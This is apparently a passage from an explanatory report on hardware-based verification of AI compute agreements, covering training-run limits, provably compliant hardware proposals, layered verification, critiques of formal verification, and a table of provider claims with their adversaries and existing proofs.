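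Limits on training are harder because they concern many chips together. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations, and each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. One chip performs about $8.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 100 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take about 11,600 chips. The chips would have to add up their counts using messages that the owner can't forge. They would also need a rule for deciding which computations belong to the same run, or the owner could split a forbidden run into permitted pieces.

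### Proposals for provable hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof should be the basis for controlling advanced AI, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They proposed "provably compliant hardware", which would come with a proof that it meets a formal specification. For example, it could work only in approved places, or stop working if its permission wasn't renewed. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the hardware's keys. AI systems would find most of the proofs, and small, simple checkers would verify them.

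The central argument is sound for the adversaries the theorem covers, but intelligence can help an attacker find a move that is not in the model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more concrete design. A small "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator would monitor its use and enforce agreed rules. Both would sit inside an enclosure that responds to tampering. The design would be open source, and the parties to an agreement could update the rules.

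Proofs should be easier if everything entering and leaving the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor, because engineers could then treat the accelerator as part of the adversary for some rules, as AWS did with its hypervisor. For example, proving that no data leaves without a valid permit might not depend on the accelerator's secret design. Proving a rule about what the accelerator computes would still require a trustworthy account of its work. Both kinds of proof also depend on the enclosure, which has to withstand an owner with plenty of time and money.

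Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely less on any single device. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they propose six largely independent layers of verification for states that agree on rules for large-scale AI. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

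The benefit of multiple layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of six layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, all six miss it with probability $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%. If one flaw would defeat all three hardware layers, the six layers effectively become four, and the probability rises to $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. Proving one hardware layer correct would lower its failure rate, but the other layers are still needed in case an assumption behind the proof is false.

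Andrew Dickson (2024) objected to this whole line of work in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so they can give strong guarantees about a model but not about the physical world it describes. Models of the world detailed enough to rule out the most serious AI threats would need far more data than anyone can collect, and he doesn't expect AI to remove this obstacle soon. He also points out that the recipient of a physical device can't check it the way a computer checks a proof attached to a program, so someone has to inspect the device repeatedly.

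Dickson is mainly concerned with much broader promises, such as that an AI system will cause no harm in the world. Access rules for a chip are far easier to guarantee because manufacturers design digital circuits to behave like a simple mathematical model, and the circuits usually do. This is also why the seL4 proofs have been useful in practice.

Attestation replaces some inspection of compute providers by letting a chip identify itself. But the key the chip uses is stored in a device that belongs to the provider, which is the party under suspicion, so the regulator still needs physical evidence that the key has not left the device.

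### Five claims and the proofs behind them

The table lists the relevant adversary for each claim a provider makes to a regulator or a tenant. The last column lists the closest published proofs, most of which cover a weaker adversary or a simpler device.

| Claim | Property to prove | Adversary | What has been proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: this is a genuine chip of this model | Only this chip can sign with its key | An owner who can open the package | Small signing devices reveal no more about their keys than specified, against an attacker at their input and output wires; no public proof for a GPU |
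| Approved firmware: the chip runs this version | The reported hash matches the code that started, and the code meets its specification | An owner who controls the host and can load altered firmware | DICE* measures firmware correctly on a microcontroller; no public proof for a complete set of GPU firmware |
| Location: the chip is in a permitted area | The chip was within distance $d$ of the server when it replied | An owner who can relay messages or extract keys | The distance limit follows from the speed of light if the key can't leave the chip; nobody has proved this condition for a GPU |
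| Tenant isolation: no customer can read another's data | One tenant's secrets don't affect what another observes | Another tenant, the hypervisor or the owner | seL4 on some processors and the Nitro Isolation Engine for covered calls, neither against physical attacks; no public proof for a shared GPU |
| Limits on use: the chips do only permitted work for permitted customers | Chips run only with a valid licence and stay below a joint limit | An owner who splits up work or hides who the customer is | No public proof for an accelerator; a customer's true identity is outside what a chip can measure |
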